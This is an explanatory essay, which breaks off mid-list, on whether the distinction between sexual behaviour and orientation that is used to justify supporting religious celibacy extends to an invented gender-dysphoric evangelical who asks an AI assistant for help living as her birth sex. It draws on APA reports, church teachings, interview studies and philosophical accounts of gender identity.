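# Whether the distinction between sexual behaviour and orientation carries over to gender identity

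## The request, and how the celibacy case is judged

The behaviour-versus-orientation distinction is the view that helping someone control their sexual behaviour differs in kind from trying to change whom they are attracted to. Many people who oppose attempts to change sexual orientation rely on this distinction when they accept that a therapist or pastor may help a religious gay adult live celibately. The distinction arose in debates about homosexuality, and it is less clear whether it also covers a person with gender dysphoria who wants, for religious reasons, to live as the sex on their birth record.

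Anna, an invented example, brings that question to an AI assistant. She is a 29-year-old evangelical Christian who was born female, refers to herself as "she" and has been diagnosed with gender dysphoria by a clinician. She believes that her faith calls her to live as a woman, and she asks the assistant to help her do it. Her message leaves open whether she also hopes her gender identity will change. The assistant has to judge what kind of request this is. If it resembles a gay believer's request for help with staying celibate, people who accept that request have a strong reason to accept Anna's. If it resembles a request to change her gender identity, the objections to trying to change someone's gender identity apply to it as well.

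Anna's birth sex is the sex recorded when she was born, which many clinical and legal texts call "sex assigned at birth". Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Gender expression is how a person presents as gendered, through clothes, name, pronouns, voice and manner. Identity and expression can differ, as when someone who feels himself to be a man goes to work every day in a skirt and under a woman's name. Gender dysphoria is distress from a mismatch between gender identity and birth sex, and it is also the name of a psychiatric diagnosis. Some people with dysphoria make a social or medical transition, but Anna is asking for neither. A social transition means living in a gender other than one's birth sex without medical steps. A medical transition uses hormones or surgery to bring the body closer to one's gender identity.

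A change effort is an attempt to alter a person's sexual orientation or gender identity through therapy, religious practice or other means. Laws against change efforts often call them conversion practices. Their definitions vary and may also include suppression, which means getting a person to hold back an identity, attraction or expression without necessarily changing it.

### Attraction, label and conduct

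The reasoning about celibacy draws heavily on the American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009). A task force of six wrote the report after other professional bodies had opposed change therapies and several studies of people who had tried to change their orientation had received wide publicity.

The task force distinguished sexual orientation, sexual orientation identity and sexual behaviour, which earlier researchers had conflated. It defined sexual orientation as a person's pattern of sexual, romantic and affectional desire, and tied that pattern to biological systems beyond conscious choice. Sexual orientation identity is how the person understands and labels that pattern, in private and in public. Sexual behaviour is what the person does, and the task force held that it may accompany orientation but isn't part of it. A man might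 desire only men, describe himself as "same-sex attracted" because he dislikes the word "gay", and sleep with nobody. He could change his label or his conduct and still desire only men.

A man who has stopped having sex with men and stopped calling himself gay may well tell a researcher that his orientation has changed, which makes the research harder to interpret. The task force reviewed the peer-reviewed studies published in English from 1960 to 2007 and found few that could show whether therapy had changed anything. The only true experiments or near-experiments dated from 1969 to 1978, and just one compared treated people with untreated people. Early samples averaged about nine subjects. The later studies were larger but mostly asked people to recall how they had felt years before, and people who have put a lot of effort into a treatment tend to overestimate its effect.

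In the better early studies, participants still felt same-sex attraction after treatment. Some showed less physical arousal in the laboratory, but there was little sign that this carried over into daily life. Early treatments that used electric shocks or nausea-inducing drugs left some people with depression, anxiety, suicidal feelings or no sexual feeling at all. The task force concluded that lasting change was unlikely and that attempting it carried some risk of harm. Samples this small hardly support a stronger conclusion, but this one is enough for the argument about celibacy, which requires only that a clinician has no good grounds for offering change.

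Some people did change how they labelled themselves and how they behaved. Some learned to ignore or tolerate their attractions. Others adopted a heterosexual identity and found a partner of the other sex, though this was less common among those with no earlier heterosexual experience, and some of these outcomes did not last.

The case for helping clients with celibacy starts from the premise that same-sex attraction is not a disorder, so there is nothing to cure, and therapy probably would not change it anyway. Adults can, however, decide how they act, and some choose celibacy on religious grounds. A clinician can therefore help such a person think the decision through and live with it, without trying to change the attraction. The task force advised therapists neither to reject nor to promote celibacy, but to ask why the client wants it, discuss the likely short- and long-term consequences,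 and explore how he will cope with what he gives up.

It found little research on whether celibacy is good for people, and did not claim that it is. Some people describe a celibate life as fulfilling, others struggle with depression and loneliness, and studies it cited suggest that only a minority of those who try to be celibate succeed. So the defence of supporting celibacy rests mostly on the person's right to decide, and much less on evidence about outcomes.

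### Two kinds of congruence

The task force used two terms to explain why a psychologist would take a religious aim of this kind seriously, and credited them to a personal communication from a colleague, W. Hathaway. Telic congruence is living in line with one's chosen values and purposes. A Catholic man has it if he turns down a relationship he wants because he has committed himself to his church's teaching and regards the resulting life as his own. Organismic congruence is living in line with one's felt experience and attractions. A woman seeks it if she leaves her marriage to a man because she has come to see her love for women as part of who she is and wants her life to match.

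Many clients feel pulled by both their felt experience and their values. Throckmorton, in *The APA report and the sexual identity therapy framework*, describes people whose attractions seem to them to be part of who they are but not to reflect how they ought to live. The task force thinks therapists can respect both religion and sexual orientation, whether they start from felt experience or from values.

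It set one limit, concluding that telic congruence built on stigma and shame is unlikely to lead to psychological well-being. Two men in the same church may both stay celibate, one because he believes in the rule and the other because he is disgusted by himself. Their conduct would look the same, so anyone helping either man has to ask about his reasons.

### The approach in practice

The Sexual Identity Therapy framework, which dates from 2006, turns much of this into a procedure. *Sexual identity therapy* (Throckmorton and Yarhouse, 2008) describes four phases. In the first, assessment, the therapist asks why the client has come and whether the motive is a considered belief or outside pressure, such as an ultimatum from a spouse or a church. In the second, advanced informed consent, the therapist explains that no major mental health organisation considers same-sex attraction an illness,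 and that nobody has run well-designed controlled studies of reorientation therapy, gay-affirmative therapy or sexual identity therapy itself. Some clients are content to stop there. The rest go on to psychotherapy and then to synthesis, in which they try living by the identity they have settled on. A client who has chosen celibacy might look for friends who support the choice and practise noticing a desire without acting on it. Some clients try a direction and decide that it is wrong for them, which Throckmorton and Yarhouse consider a valuable discovery.

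The client chooses the goal, which may be a gay identity with revised religious beliefs, or a life organised around religious identity with the unwanted attractions still present. Throckmorton and Yarhouse measure success by the client's satisfaction and mental health, not by any change in attraction. They also tell therapists to seek consultation and consider a referral if they notice themselves trying to talk a client out of a choice.

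The task force cited the framework with approval in several places. Its approval is a little less independent than it looks, because both men were among the scholars who reviewed drafts of the report.

Gay Christians have their own vocabulary for the disagreement. Yarhouse, O’Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Meaning of “Side B” to Conventionally Religious Transgender Christians*, trace it to a ministry called Bridges Across the Divide, which assigned letters to the positions:

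- **Side A** holds that same-sex sexual behaviour can be morally permissible in some relationships, such as marriage.
- **Side B** holds that such behaviour is wrong while being gay is not. Its adherents may live celibately or marry someone of the other sex, and many are comfortable with the phrase "gay Christian". Some transgender Christians have adopted the label too.
- **Side X** holds that the attraction is wrong as well as the behaviour, and that believers should change their orientation as part of becoming holy.
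- **Side Y** shares Side X's moral view of the attraction but has less confidence that it can change.

There is also a Side C, for people who have not made up their minds. The celibacy reasoning fits Side B closely, because a Side B man who asks for help with celibacy wants help with his conduct. A Side X man may ask for the same thing as the first stage of a plan to be rid of his attractions, so a helper cannot tell from the word "celibacy" alone which kind of help he wants. The reasoning fits Side Y less well, because the believer gives up on change but still regards the attraction itself as a moral problem, which could easily lead to the shame that the task force warned about.

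### What has changed since 2009

In a resolution adopted alongside the report and printed in the American Psychological Association's *APA Policy Statements on Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, & Transgender Concerns* (2009), the Association's council found insufficient evidence to support therapy aimed at change and told psychologists not to promise change. The council added that people could get the benefits they reported from change programmes by other means, an important finding for religious clients. The task force had found that those benefits, such as company, less isolation and help with living by one's faith, were much the same as those of any mutual support group.

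In February 2021, according to Metro Weekly's *American Psychological Association opposes gender identity change efforts* (2021), the Association updated its policy on orientation and adopted a separate resolution against efforts to change gender identity. The American Psychological Association's *APA Resolution on Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2021) defines sexual orientation as patterns in attraction and behaviour, the identity related to those patterns, and associated experiences such as fantasy. The 2009 task force also mentioned behaviour and identity, but settled on a narrower definition that excluded both.

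A man who gives up sex has not changed his orientation under the narrow definition, but under the broad one he has changed one component of it, and a critic could say that whoever helped him took part in changing his orientation. The definition alone is weak evidence that the Association now condemns support for celibacy. But defenders of that support can no longer rely only on the Association's vocabulary, and have to explain what the helper is trying to achieve.

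### Three conditions, and a criticism

The case that the task force and Throckmorton and Yarhouse make for this kind of help depends on three conditions, although neither source presents them as a list.

The helper leaves the trait alone. The work concerns conduct, and perhaps how to live with desire, and nobody counts weaker desire as progress.

The person chose the aim knowing the alternatives and without facing an ultimatum, though a client's choice does not justify every treatment. Advocates of change therapy argued that offering it respects self-determination. The task force rejected this argument because the clinician would be providing a treatment that lacked good evidence and carried some risk of harm.

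The helper doesn't falsely promise that the person's orientation will change. In 2009 the American Psychological Association identified hoping for change and then failing as a significant cause of distress and negative self-image among people who had tried. The helper is also honest that many people attempt celibacy and fail to keep it up.

The main criticism is that support for celibacy can be a change effort under another name. A man who spends years policing his desires and avoiding gay friends is doing much of what change programmes asked of their members. His choice may not be very free either. In a small British survey that the task force cited, many former clients of change therapy said they had sought it because of hostile families, a hostile society and the criminal law. Critics can also point to the framework itself. Throckmorton and Yarhouse list efforts to modify orientation among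 the options a therapist should explain, and they quote with approval the psychologist Douglas Haldeman's view that clients who want conversion therapy "must not be discouraged".

They anticipated the charge and wrote that their guidelines are not reorientation protocols "in disguise". Throckmorton says more bluntly in *Sexual Identity Therapy is Not Reparative Therapy*, "We do not offer change interventions". Reparative therapy aims to make gay people straight. He adds that reparative therapists would not face the scrutiny they do if they only accompanied clients through a conflict of values.

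The reply is a good one for therapists who work as he describes. It doesn't cover a helper who adopts the language but keeps the old purpose, and there is a precedent for that. The American Psychological Association's task force noted that some change programmes taught gay men traditionally masculine behaviour to alter their orientation. The exercises all concerned conduct, but their purpose was still to change attraction. There was no evidence that they did so, and Haldeman, who worked with men who had been through change efforts, thought their self-esteem had been damaged by being taught that being gay made them less masculine. So a helper cannot satisfy the first condition just by keeping to behaviour.

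That precedent is uncomfortably close to Anna's request, since she might mostly want help with clothes and manner. To meet the conditions, the help would have to leave her gender identity alone rather than work on it through her expression. Living as a woman would have to be her own aim, not one set by a church or a relative, and the assistant would have to help without letting her believe that the dysphoria will fade. The 2009 report doesn't settle her case, because the task force reviewed only research on orientation and left gender identity to another group. The first condition is also harder to apply to her. Someone helping a gay man stay celibate knows to leave his orientation alone, but Anna has both a gender identity and distress about its mismatch with her body, and nobody thinks a helper should leave the distress alone.

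## What religious teaching asks of a gender-dysphoric believer

A church that asks its gay members to be celibate forbids an act, so a member who agrees knows what he is giving up. Religious rules about gender vary more. Some cover medical procedures, some cover clothes and hair, others cover a person's name and social role, and a few cover how believers think of themselves. What it would mean to help Anna depends on which kind of rule she has in mind.

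### Rules about the body

The Catholic Church's ruling is mainly about medical intervention. The Vatican's doctrinal office concluded in *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration on human dignity approved by Pope Francis, that any sex-change intervention "as a rule" risks threatening the dignity a person has had since conception. It reasoned that a human being is inseparably body and soul, that the body's sex is part of what God has given, and that people should accept this gift as it was made. The one explicit exception is treatment for genital abnormalities, whether present at birth or developing later, which the office does not count as a sex change.

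The declaration's specific ruling on gender is about medical procedures, and its paragraphs on gender contain no rule about haircuts or pronouns. But the office also wrote that sex and its social role "can be distinguished but not separated", and it rejected attempts to obscure the difference between men and women. A strict reader could extend that to social transition.

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the office, returned to the words "as a rule" in a talk for a theology faculty in Cologne, *La dignità ontologica della persona in Dignitas infinita* (2025). He said that changing sex differs from ordinary cosmetic surgery or an operation to cure a disease because the person is claiming a change of identity. He added that the phrase allows for cases outside the norm, such as severe dysphoria that makes life unbearable or could lead to suicide, and that these need careful evaluation.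 He did not say what the evaluation should conclude, so his remarks do not amount to permission to transition in those cases. According to Catholic News Service's *Cardinal*, the office published the talk on its own website, which gives it some standing, though less than the declaration.

The American bishops have since applied the teaching to hospitals. In November 2025 they voted overwhelmingly to make a ban on gender-affirming care at Catholic hospitals official, according to Associated Press' *U.S. bishops officially ban gender-affirming care at Catholic hospitals* (2025). The ban is in the seventh edition of the USCCB's *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025). Washington Examiner's *US bishops vote to ban transgender surgeries at Catholic hospitals* reports that it covers surgical, hormonal and genetic interventions intended to alter the body's fundamental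 order. The directives govern what hospitals provide, so they offer a Catholic patient little guidance on how to dress or what to call herself.

More recent signals from Rome have concerned homosexuality. Associated Press' *Vatican sending new signals of openness but limitations in outreach* (2026) reported that a Vatican working group published testimony from two gay married Catholics in May 2026. One of them criticised the counselling he had received from Courage, a Catholic group that helps people with same-sex attraction live chastely. Courage called the account unjust and said it had never been involved in reparative therapy. The working group's report is not binding, but the dispute shows that some people who received help with celibacy are critical of it, even though defenders of the behaviour-versus-orientation distinction treat such help as the easy case.

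A Catholic in Anna's position would already be following the rule about procedures, since she wants none. If she asked for help with clothes and manner, she would be asking for something the ruling on sex change doesn't specifically require.

### Rules about dress, role and self-description

Many Protestant rules cover more of daily life. In Christian Today's *A Christian approach to transgenderism*, the lay Anglican theologian Martin Davie makes a conservative case. He starts from Genesis, which links being male or female to having children, and argues that sex is fixed at conception and that no treatment can change it. He also cites Deuteronomy 22:5, which forbids cross-dressing, and 1 Corinthians 11, where Paul discusses how men and women should wear their hair. Davie takes both passages to mean that Christians should live visibly as the sex God gave them, though he doesn't think this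 commits them to all of their society's stereotypes.

Davie also asks for more than dressing according to one's sex. He considers it a sin to decide to identify as the other sex, even for someone who sincerely feels that they belong to it. He quotes the ethicist Oliver O'Donovan, who describes accepting one's sex and learning to love it as a moral task. Someone could wear a skirt every day out of obedience without accepting or loving their sex.

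Another conservative writer reads the same verses more narrowly. In Ransom Fellowship's *Christian Faithfulness and Gender Dysphoria*, a pastor describes Chris, a young member of the congregation who was born female, attempted suicide twice in high school and later decided to live as a man. The pastor agrees with Davie that nobody can change their sex, but thinks Deuteronomy 22:5 mainly targets same-sex sexual behaviour and also forbids disguising one's sex for sexual exploitation or sin. The pastor takes Paul's remarks on hair to concern what hairstyles signified in Corinth at the time.

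The pastor uses Chris's chosen name and male pronouns, and very cautiously accepts that some interventions might help a person live more coherently. The pastor argues that in a fallen world the parts that make up someone's sex can conflict, so anatomy is occasionally misleading. The pastor expects such exceptions to be rare and thinks that self-diagnosis isn't enough to establish one, and that people who know about the person's mind and body should support the conclusion.

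The Nashville Statement, which a coalition of American evangelicals issued in 2017, is the clearest example of a rule about self-understanding. Its signatories deny that a transgender "self-conception" fits God's purposes, and they affirm that God's grace enables people to give it up. They object to a homosexual self-conception in the same terms, which puts them at odds with Side B Christians who call themselves gay. If Anna's church follows the statement, it would expect her to think of herself as a woman as well as dress as one. A helper who worked on how she thinks of herself would be working on her gender identity.

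In a 2014 resolution, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, held that birth sex determines gender identity, whatever a person's own perception. In the same resolution, they opposed hormones and surgery meant to match the body to that perception. Such resolutions don't bind local congregations, so a pastor could be stricter or more lenient than the text.

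The rules of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints resemble the celibacy rule more closely. Under its handbook, as revised in August 2024, the church restricts participation by people who transition medically or socially. It counts a change of dress, name or pronouns as social transition if the purpose is to present as something other than one's birth sex. Members who feel a mismatch with their birth sex but do not transition can take part fully if they otherwise meet the church's standards. A Latter-day Saint in Anna's position could therefore say fairly exactly what she had to avoid, and someone could help her without trying to change her sense of who she is.

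Some churches permit transition. In 2018 the Church of England's bishops issued guidance on how clergy could use an existing service, in which people affirm their baptismal faith, to mark someone's transition. Davie, who opposes the change, describes acceptance of a person's chosen sex as the prevailing view in his church, and notes that it has a transgender archdeacon, Rachel Mann. Davie and the bishops are both Anglican, so a helper cannot tell what a believer thinks she must do just from knowing that she is Anglican.

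### Iran, where the two questions come apart

Iran's religious authorities permit transition but forbid homosexual acts, and sex between men can carry the death penalty. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution, wrote in the 1960s that changing sex does not break Islamic law. He confirmed this in the 1980s after Maryam Khatoon Molkara, a transgender woman, appealed to him in person. Iranians who pass medical and legal vetting can have surgery and then change their identity papers.

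Condemning homosexual acts while permitting transition is consistent if people can change sex. A trans woman who has completed the process then counts as a woman, and her marriage to a man breaks no rule about same-sex conduct. On Davie's view that nobody can change sex, the same marriage would be between two men. Khomeini and Davie both condemn homosexual acts, but they disagree about transition because they disagree about what makes someone male or female.

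A believer's view of homosexuality is therefore weak evidence of her view of transition. Iran also shows the risk of treating the two as a single question. Human rights groups have reported that some families, doctors and officials there press gay men and lesbians towards surgery, because transition would make their relationships lawful. A person whose difficulty concerned attraction may then have irreversible surgery intended for gender dysphoria. Khomeini's ruling doesn't represent Islam as a whole, though, since he wrote as a Shia jurist and many Sunni scholars reject transition for people who have no intersex condition.

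### Yarhouse's three frameworks

Mark Yarhouse, the psychologist who developed the Sexual Identity Therapy framework with Throckmorton, has tried to explain why Christians disagree so much about gender dysphoria. *Understanding Gender Dysphoria* (Yarhouse, 2015) describes three "lenses" through which people see it.

The integrity framework starts from the theologian Robert Gagnon's idea that maleness or femaleness is sacred and "stamped on one's body". On this view, identifying with the other sex threatens to dishonour the order of creation. Someone who reasons this way would welcome Anna's request and encourage her to live as a woman, and might also want her to stop identifying as anything else. Yarhouse thinks this framework reflects the Bible's teaching on sex and gender most clearly, but he admits that it may be hard to find a "line" in thought, behaviour and manner that marks cross-gender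 identification. A man committed to celibacy can usually tell whether he has kept to it, but Anna could worry about whether a jacket or a way of sitting had crossed the line.

On the disability framework, dysphoria results from living in a fallen world, much like depression or anxiety. People don't choose the condition, but they can respond to it rightly or wrongly. An adviser who took this view would tell Anna that she has done nothing wrong by being dysphoric. The adviser could support her plan to live as a woman, but would pay attention to her distress and be open to some cross-gender expression if she found the plan unbearable.

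People who hold the diversity framework see being transgender as something to celebrate. Some want to do away with conventional ideas of sex and gender, but Yarhouse doesn't attribute that to all of them. He thinks the framework appeals to people because it gives them a sense of who they are and where they belong. An adviser who held it would probably ask Anna whether she had met transgender Christians who see their identity as part of God's design, and whether she wants to live as a woman or has only been told that she must. An adviser who took her own account seriously could still conclude that she wants to.

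Yarhouse draws on all three. He rejects the teaching that dysphoria comes from wilful disobedience, and he writes that urging people to act according to their birth sex while ignoring extreme discomfort isn't pastoral care. In the second edition of *Understanding Gender Dysphoria* (2025), he sees value in encouraging people "to resolve the conflicts in keeping with their birth sex if possible". If that fails, he favours managing the conflict by the least invasive means, as he advises his clients to do. He counts surgery as the most invasive.

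"Resolve" could mean two things in Anna's case. She might settle on living as a woman while her gender identity stayed as it was, or her gender identity might come to match her birth sex. A helper who tried to bring about the second outcome would be doing what the behaviour-versus-orientation distinction is supposed to rule out. Yarhouse himself reports little optimism about resolving the conflict that way in adults.

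He also borrows a list of four adult outcomes from Richard Carroll, a clinician who considered what happens when a child's gender conflict lasts into adulthood. In one, the case remains unresolved because the clinician loses contact with the person. In another, the person lives in accordance with their birth sex and its usual role. Yarhouse's example is Crystal, whose dysphoria has come and gone since childhood. She copes with it, presents as a woman and has been married for 12 years to a man who knows about it.

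Other people engage in cross-gender behaviour from time to time. Bert, who was born male, wears women's underwear that only his wife knows about, has grown his hair and may wear light makeup. This has been enough to manage his dysphoria. Still others take on a cross-gender role through surgery, as Sara did after a 25-year transition. At their first meeting, she told Yarhouse that she might have sinned, but that her distress had been excruciating and she had thought she would take her life.

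Crystal's life is close to what Anna seems to want, and nothing in Yarhouse's description suggests that Crystal's dysphoria had to disappear first. Her case shows that such a life is possible but not how common it is, and the people who lost contact with their clinicians may have fared differently. Someone who lives full-time in another gender without surgery also doesn't fit clearly anywhere on Carroll's list. Bert's case matters for Anna too, because his private measures would break a strict rule about dress but fall well short of what the Vatican or the Southern Baptists mean by altering the body.

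### Thirteen Side B transgender Christians

Researchers at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, and a colleague at Asbury Theological Seminary published two papers based on interviews with 13 transgender Christians who called themselves Side B. In one, Yarhouse and colleagues asked what Side B means when applied to gender identity and expression. In the other, *Journeys of Side B transgender Christians* (2025), O'Connor, Hardyman and colleagues asked how the same people had arrived at the position.

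The researchers recruited all 13 participants through Posture Shift, a ministry that trains church leaders on including and caring for LGBT people and reflects a Side B perspective. They were aged 22 to 46, with a median age of 27. Eight were female at birth and five male. Most were white Protestants, and 11 went to church every week. Five had a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, six identified themselves as having it, and two were seeking a diagnosis.

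The interviews were semi-structured, with set topics but room for people to answer at length. The team analysed them using consensual qualitative research, in which several researchers read the transcripts, agreed on the themes in each interview and across the group, and had an outside auditor check their work.

| Study | Theme | Participants, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Yarhouse and colleagues | There are several valid ways to reconcile gender identity and faith | 11 |
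| | Seeking God's guidance on identity and way of life | 8 |
| | Using transgender or non-binary labels | 8 |
| | Gender dysphoria is a real struggle | 8 |
| | Living in line with birth sex | 7 |
| | Side B is ambiguous when applied to gender | 6 |
| O’Connor and colleagues | Balancing personal experience with the Bible | 13 |
| | Struggling to reconcile faith and gender identity | 12 |
| | Reinterpreting scripture | 11 |
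| | Psychological distress and ways of coping | 9 |
| | How body and soul are related | 8 |
| | Reading the creation story more inclusively | 7 |
| | Shame | 7 |
| | God's love and acceptance | 7 |

The numbers count participants whose interviews contained a theme, so the fact that seven favoured living in line with birth sex does not mean the other six opposed it. Some participants held views that seem to be in tension. One defined Side B as living in line with one's birth sex, including in dress and pronouns, as far as a person can without severe dysphoria, but was unwilling to forbid transition to someone too distressed to leave the house or look in a mirror. Another thought there might be allowances for transition in "a life or death situation". These positions are close to the exception that Fernández left open, though the participants reached them without a ruling from a church office.

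Others drew the line elsewhere. One, who had already transitioned, wondered whether that put them "outside the mold", and understood Side B as saying no to sexual activity while still embracing being trans. Another had ruled out medical transition and wanted peace with the body God had given, but did not want to spend life masking or "pretending to be an ultra-feminine individual". A third applied the religious rule to self-description, using the word "trans" but feeling convicted not to say "trans man" because "I'm not a man".

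Among gay Christians, the label "Side B" at least identifies the conduct its adherents give up. Yarhouse and colleagues conclude that how it applies to gender is "still in flux", and the interviews support this conclusion. If Anna called herself Side B, the assistant would learn something about her view of same-sex relationships but little about what clothes she thinks she may wear.

The later paper gives more detail on how participants came to their convictions, some of it troubling. One had felt that the only remaining options were transition or suicide. One described surgery as life-changing and enormously helpful, while another felt immediately afterwards that it had been a mistake and feared that nobody would want "damaged goods". Another said that believing in God's love, even while presenting as trans, had given them the freedom to detransition. Another had felt God calling them to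 transition. Seven of the 13 spoke of shame, the danger that the American Psychological Association's task force had warned about.

Thirteen people from one ministry can't show how most transgender Christians live, or even most Side B ones. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting this way may have missed people with no link to such ministries or with other interpretations of Side B. It would also tend to miss believers who tried to live by a rule about gender and then left their churches. The participants described their own lives only once, and neither paper followed them over time or tested whether those living as their birth sex were doing better or worse than the others. The studies are much better evidence that believers hold a variety of rules, since even a small group that shared a label disagreed about transition.

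### Asking Anna about her rule

Before helping Anna, the assistant needs to ask which rule she holds and what it forbids. The name of her church is less useful than her own account, because she may disagree with the church's official text or never have read it. The assistant should ask what she thinks she must do or stop doing, whether she believes dysphoria is itself a sin, and whether she thinks the rule has exceptions if her distress becomes severe.

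Her answers could change the task greatly. If she objects only to hormones and surgery, she may be free to keep her hair short and wear men's shirts, and an assistant that offered tips on femininity would be adding demands her faith doesn't make. If she believes she should dress and be known as a woman, an assistant can give practical help with clothes, introductions and difficult days. If she believes she must stop thinking of herself as anything other than a woman, she is asking for help with her gender identity, and the defence of celibacy support, which depends on leaving the trait alone, would not cover it.

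## Whether expression relates to gender identity as sexual behaviour relates to orientation

The defence of helping a gay man stay celibate depends on a distinction between his attraction and his conduct. Anyone who applies the same defence to Anna has to say what corresponds to each in her case. At least three answers are possible, and they lead to different conclusions about her request.

| Mapping | What corresponds to attraction | What corresponds to sexual acts | Does the distinction carry over? |
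|---|---|---|---|
| Felt identity | Felt gender identity | Gender expression and transition | Yes |
| Dysphoria | Gender dysphoria | No discrete act, since everyone presents as something all day | In part |
| Lived gender | Nothing separate from how the person lives | Gender expression, which is itself part of the identity | No |

Suppose Anna has felt male since childhood. On the felt-identity mapping, this feeling is like a gay man's attraction to men, because she did not choose it and it stays with her whatever she wears. When she goes to work in a skirt, she is like a gay man who does not have sex with men. Helen Watt, a bioethicist at the Anscombe Bioethics Centre in Oxford, makes a similar comparison in *Gender Transition* (2019). She thinks there is a strong moral case against transition, but she sees dysphoria and same-sex attraction as alike in several ways. Both can be deep-seated,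 both may have biological as well as social causes, and those causes do not settle how the person ought to live.

The dysphoria mapping starts from Anna's distress, which, like attraction, doesn't go away because someone decides it should. But Anna can't abstain from gender expression the way a celibate man abstains from sex. If she takes off a man's jacket, she has to put on something else, and that also presents her as something. The distinction still partly carries over, because a helper can support how she lives without trying to change who she feels she is. But a helper should also try to ease her distress, which isn't true of attraction.

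On the lived-gender mapping, having a gender consists at least partly in living in it, through clothes, a name and how other people treat you. If Anna stopped doing everything she thinks of as masculine, she would be giving up part of her identity, and anyone who helped her would be helping to change it, whatever they intended. The sexologist John Money, who opened a clinic for transsexual medicine at Johns Hopkins University in 1966, gave an influential medical definition that suggests the same view. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Hernandez and Bell, 2025) recounts that he defined gender identity as the "private experience of gender role" and gender role as the "public manifestation of gender identity". If they are two sides of one thing, it is hard to see how a helper could change only the public side. But Money's definition does not imply that the private experience ends when the public role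 does.

### What gender identity might be

Which mapping is right depends on what gender identity is, and defining it as a person's own sense of their gender doesn't explain what that sense consists of. Jenkins (2018), in *Toward an account of gender identity*, points out that common definitions are circular. If a female gender identity is a sense of oneself as a woman, and a woman is a person with a female gender identity, both definitions explain little.

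Julia Serano, a biologist and trans woman, proposed in her 2007 book *Whipping Girl* that people have a deep, unchosen sense of which sex their body ought to be. She calls this subconscious sex and distinguishes it from how people consciously identify and from how masculine or feminine they are. For example, a woman can have short hair and a man's wardrobe without ever feeling that her body should be male, and a trans woman can feel strongly that her body should be female but have no interest in dresses.

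Serano's view fits the felt-identity mapping best. If Anna has a male subconscious sex, her clothes didn't cause it and changing them wouldn't remove it. But subconscious sex mainly concerns the body, so the closest thing to acting on it would be medical transition, which Anna has decided against. Serano also thinks that a mismatch between subconscious sex and the body is painful in itself, so on her view we should expect Anna's distress to continue even if the plan to live as a woman goes well.

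The main difficulty is that many people notice no such sense in themselves. Serano argues that people rarely notice it when it matches their body, which is plausible but makes the idea hard to test. Hernandez and Bell, both trans philosophers, give another reason for caution about any theory of an innate inner gender. They say that in the 1970s doctors assessed trans patients with a single textbook, which patients read and passed around so that they could give the answers that led to surgery. The similar stories many patients told their doctors are therefore weak evidence that they all had the same experience. Hernandez and Bell accept that some trans people do recognise themselves in that story. Anna may be one of them, but an assistant shouldn't suggest this to her.

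In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) proposes that a person has a female gender identity if her internal "map" is formed to guide someone whom society classes as a woman through the social and material realities typical of women as a class. The map need not be conscious or designed by anyone. It is reflected in the norms she takes to apply to her, whether or not she obeys them.

Jenkins uses the example of leg hair. One woman finds visible hair on her legs embarrassing and removes it. Another is content to leave it, but she knows that she is breaking a norm for people like her. Most men also leave the hair on their legs, but they aren't conscious of breaking any norm of feminine appearance. On Jenkins's account, both women have a female gender identity, although only one complies with the norm.

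So a person can act against the norms that her map marks as hers. Jenkins also wants her theory to cover trans women who tell nobody that they are trans and are taken for men by everyone around them. If a trans woman who lives as a man can have a female gender identity, then Anna can have a male one while she lives as a woman. This supports the felt-identity mapping, although Jenkins developed her account to include trans people, not to defend requests like Anna's.

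On Jenkins's account, maps can also change. She adapted the idea of a map from the philosopher Sally Haslanger's work on race. Haslanger, who is white, thought that years of raising adopted Black children had changed her own racial identity, because she had come to consider and respond to the norms of the local Black community every day. If years of practice can alter a racial map, years of living as a woman might alter Anna's gender map. A helper who only wanted to support her conduct might then contribute to a change that neither of them had planned.

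Anna's map may not be simply male. She believes that norms for women apply to her because her faith says so, and Jenkins allows for mixed identities, in which a map is suited partly to guiding a man and partly to guiding a woman. This leads to a known objection that, on Jenkins's account, some people don't have the gender identity they think they have. Anna, for example, might sincerely say that she feels male but have a map that is largely a woman's. Jenkins tries to answer this objection in her later article.

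**Gender as something a person claims.** The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher avoids that problem by giving the person's own word more authority. Woollard (2026) explains and defends her account in *First-Person Authority over Gender*. Bettcher describes how people speak in some trans communities, where someone who says "I am a woman" is taking on a category that makes sense of her life and gives her reasons to act in certain ways, rather than reporting a fact about her body or psychology.

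Philosophers disagree about how much authority this gives her. In *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity*, Rea distinguishes ethical authority, which makes it wrong for others to attribute a different gender to her, from epistemic authority, which means she is better placed than they are to judge what her gender is. He reads Bettcher's 2009 paper as claiming only the ethical kind. Woollard thinks the account supports both kinds and a third, on which a successful claim to a gender makes it true that the person has that gender.

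Woollard does not think this authority is absolute. A claim can fail if it doesn't fit the person's overall pattern of actions and attitudes. Her clearest example is the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022, whose lawyers then said their client was non-binary. But she thinks other people almost never know enough about someone's life to conclude that a claim has failed.

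Suppose Anna says, "I am a man, and I live as a woman because I believe God asks it of me." Wearing a skirt hardly undermines her claim, because her religious reason explains why her conduct doesn't match it. Bettcher's account therefore supports the felt-identity mapping for clothes. For self-description, however, it supports the lived-gender mapping, because on this account being a man depends on claiming to be one. If a helper persuaded Anna to stop making the claim, even to herself, the helper would remove what made it true.

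Woollard holds that if Anna has never claimed to be a man, nobody else can be justified in believing that she is one. An assistant that told her she was "really" a man would be making the same kind of mistake as one that told a trans man he was really a woman. But Anna's use of "she" doesn't show what she claims. In many evangelical churches the word "woman" refers to a person's sex, so when Anna calls herself a woman she may only be reporting what is on her birth record.

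Hernandez and Bell prefer a simpler view: a person's gender identity is just the gender she identifies as. They think there is nothing deeper for a theory to describe. On this view, changing how Anna dresses would not change her gender identity, but changing which gender she identifies as would.

**Gender as social position.** Haslanger's account of gender itself, which Jenkins sets out and criticises, is very different from the map. Someone is a woman if three things are true of her regularly and for the most part:

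- People observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
- The dominant ideas of her society mark people with those features as belonging in positions that are in fact subordinate.
- This contributes to her actually being in a subordinate position.

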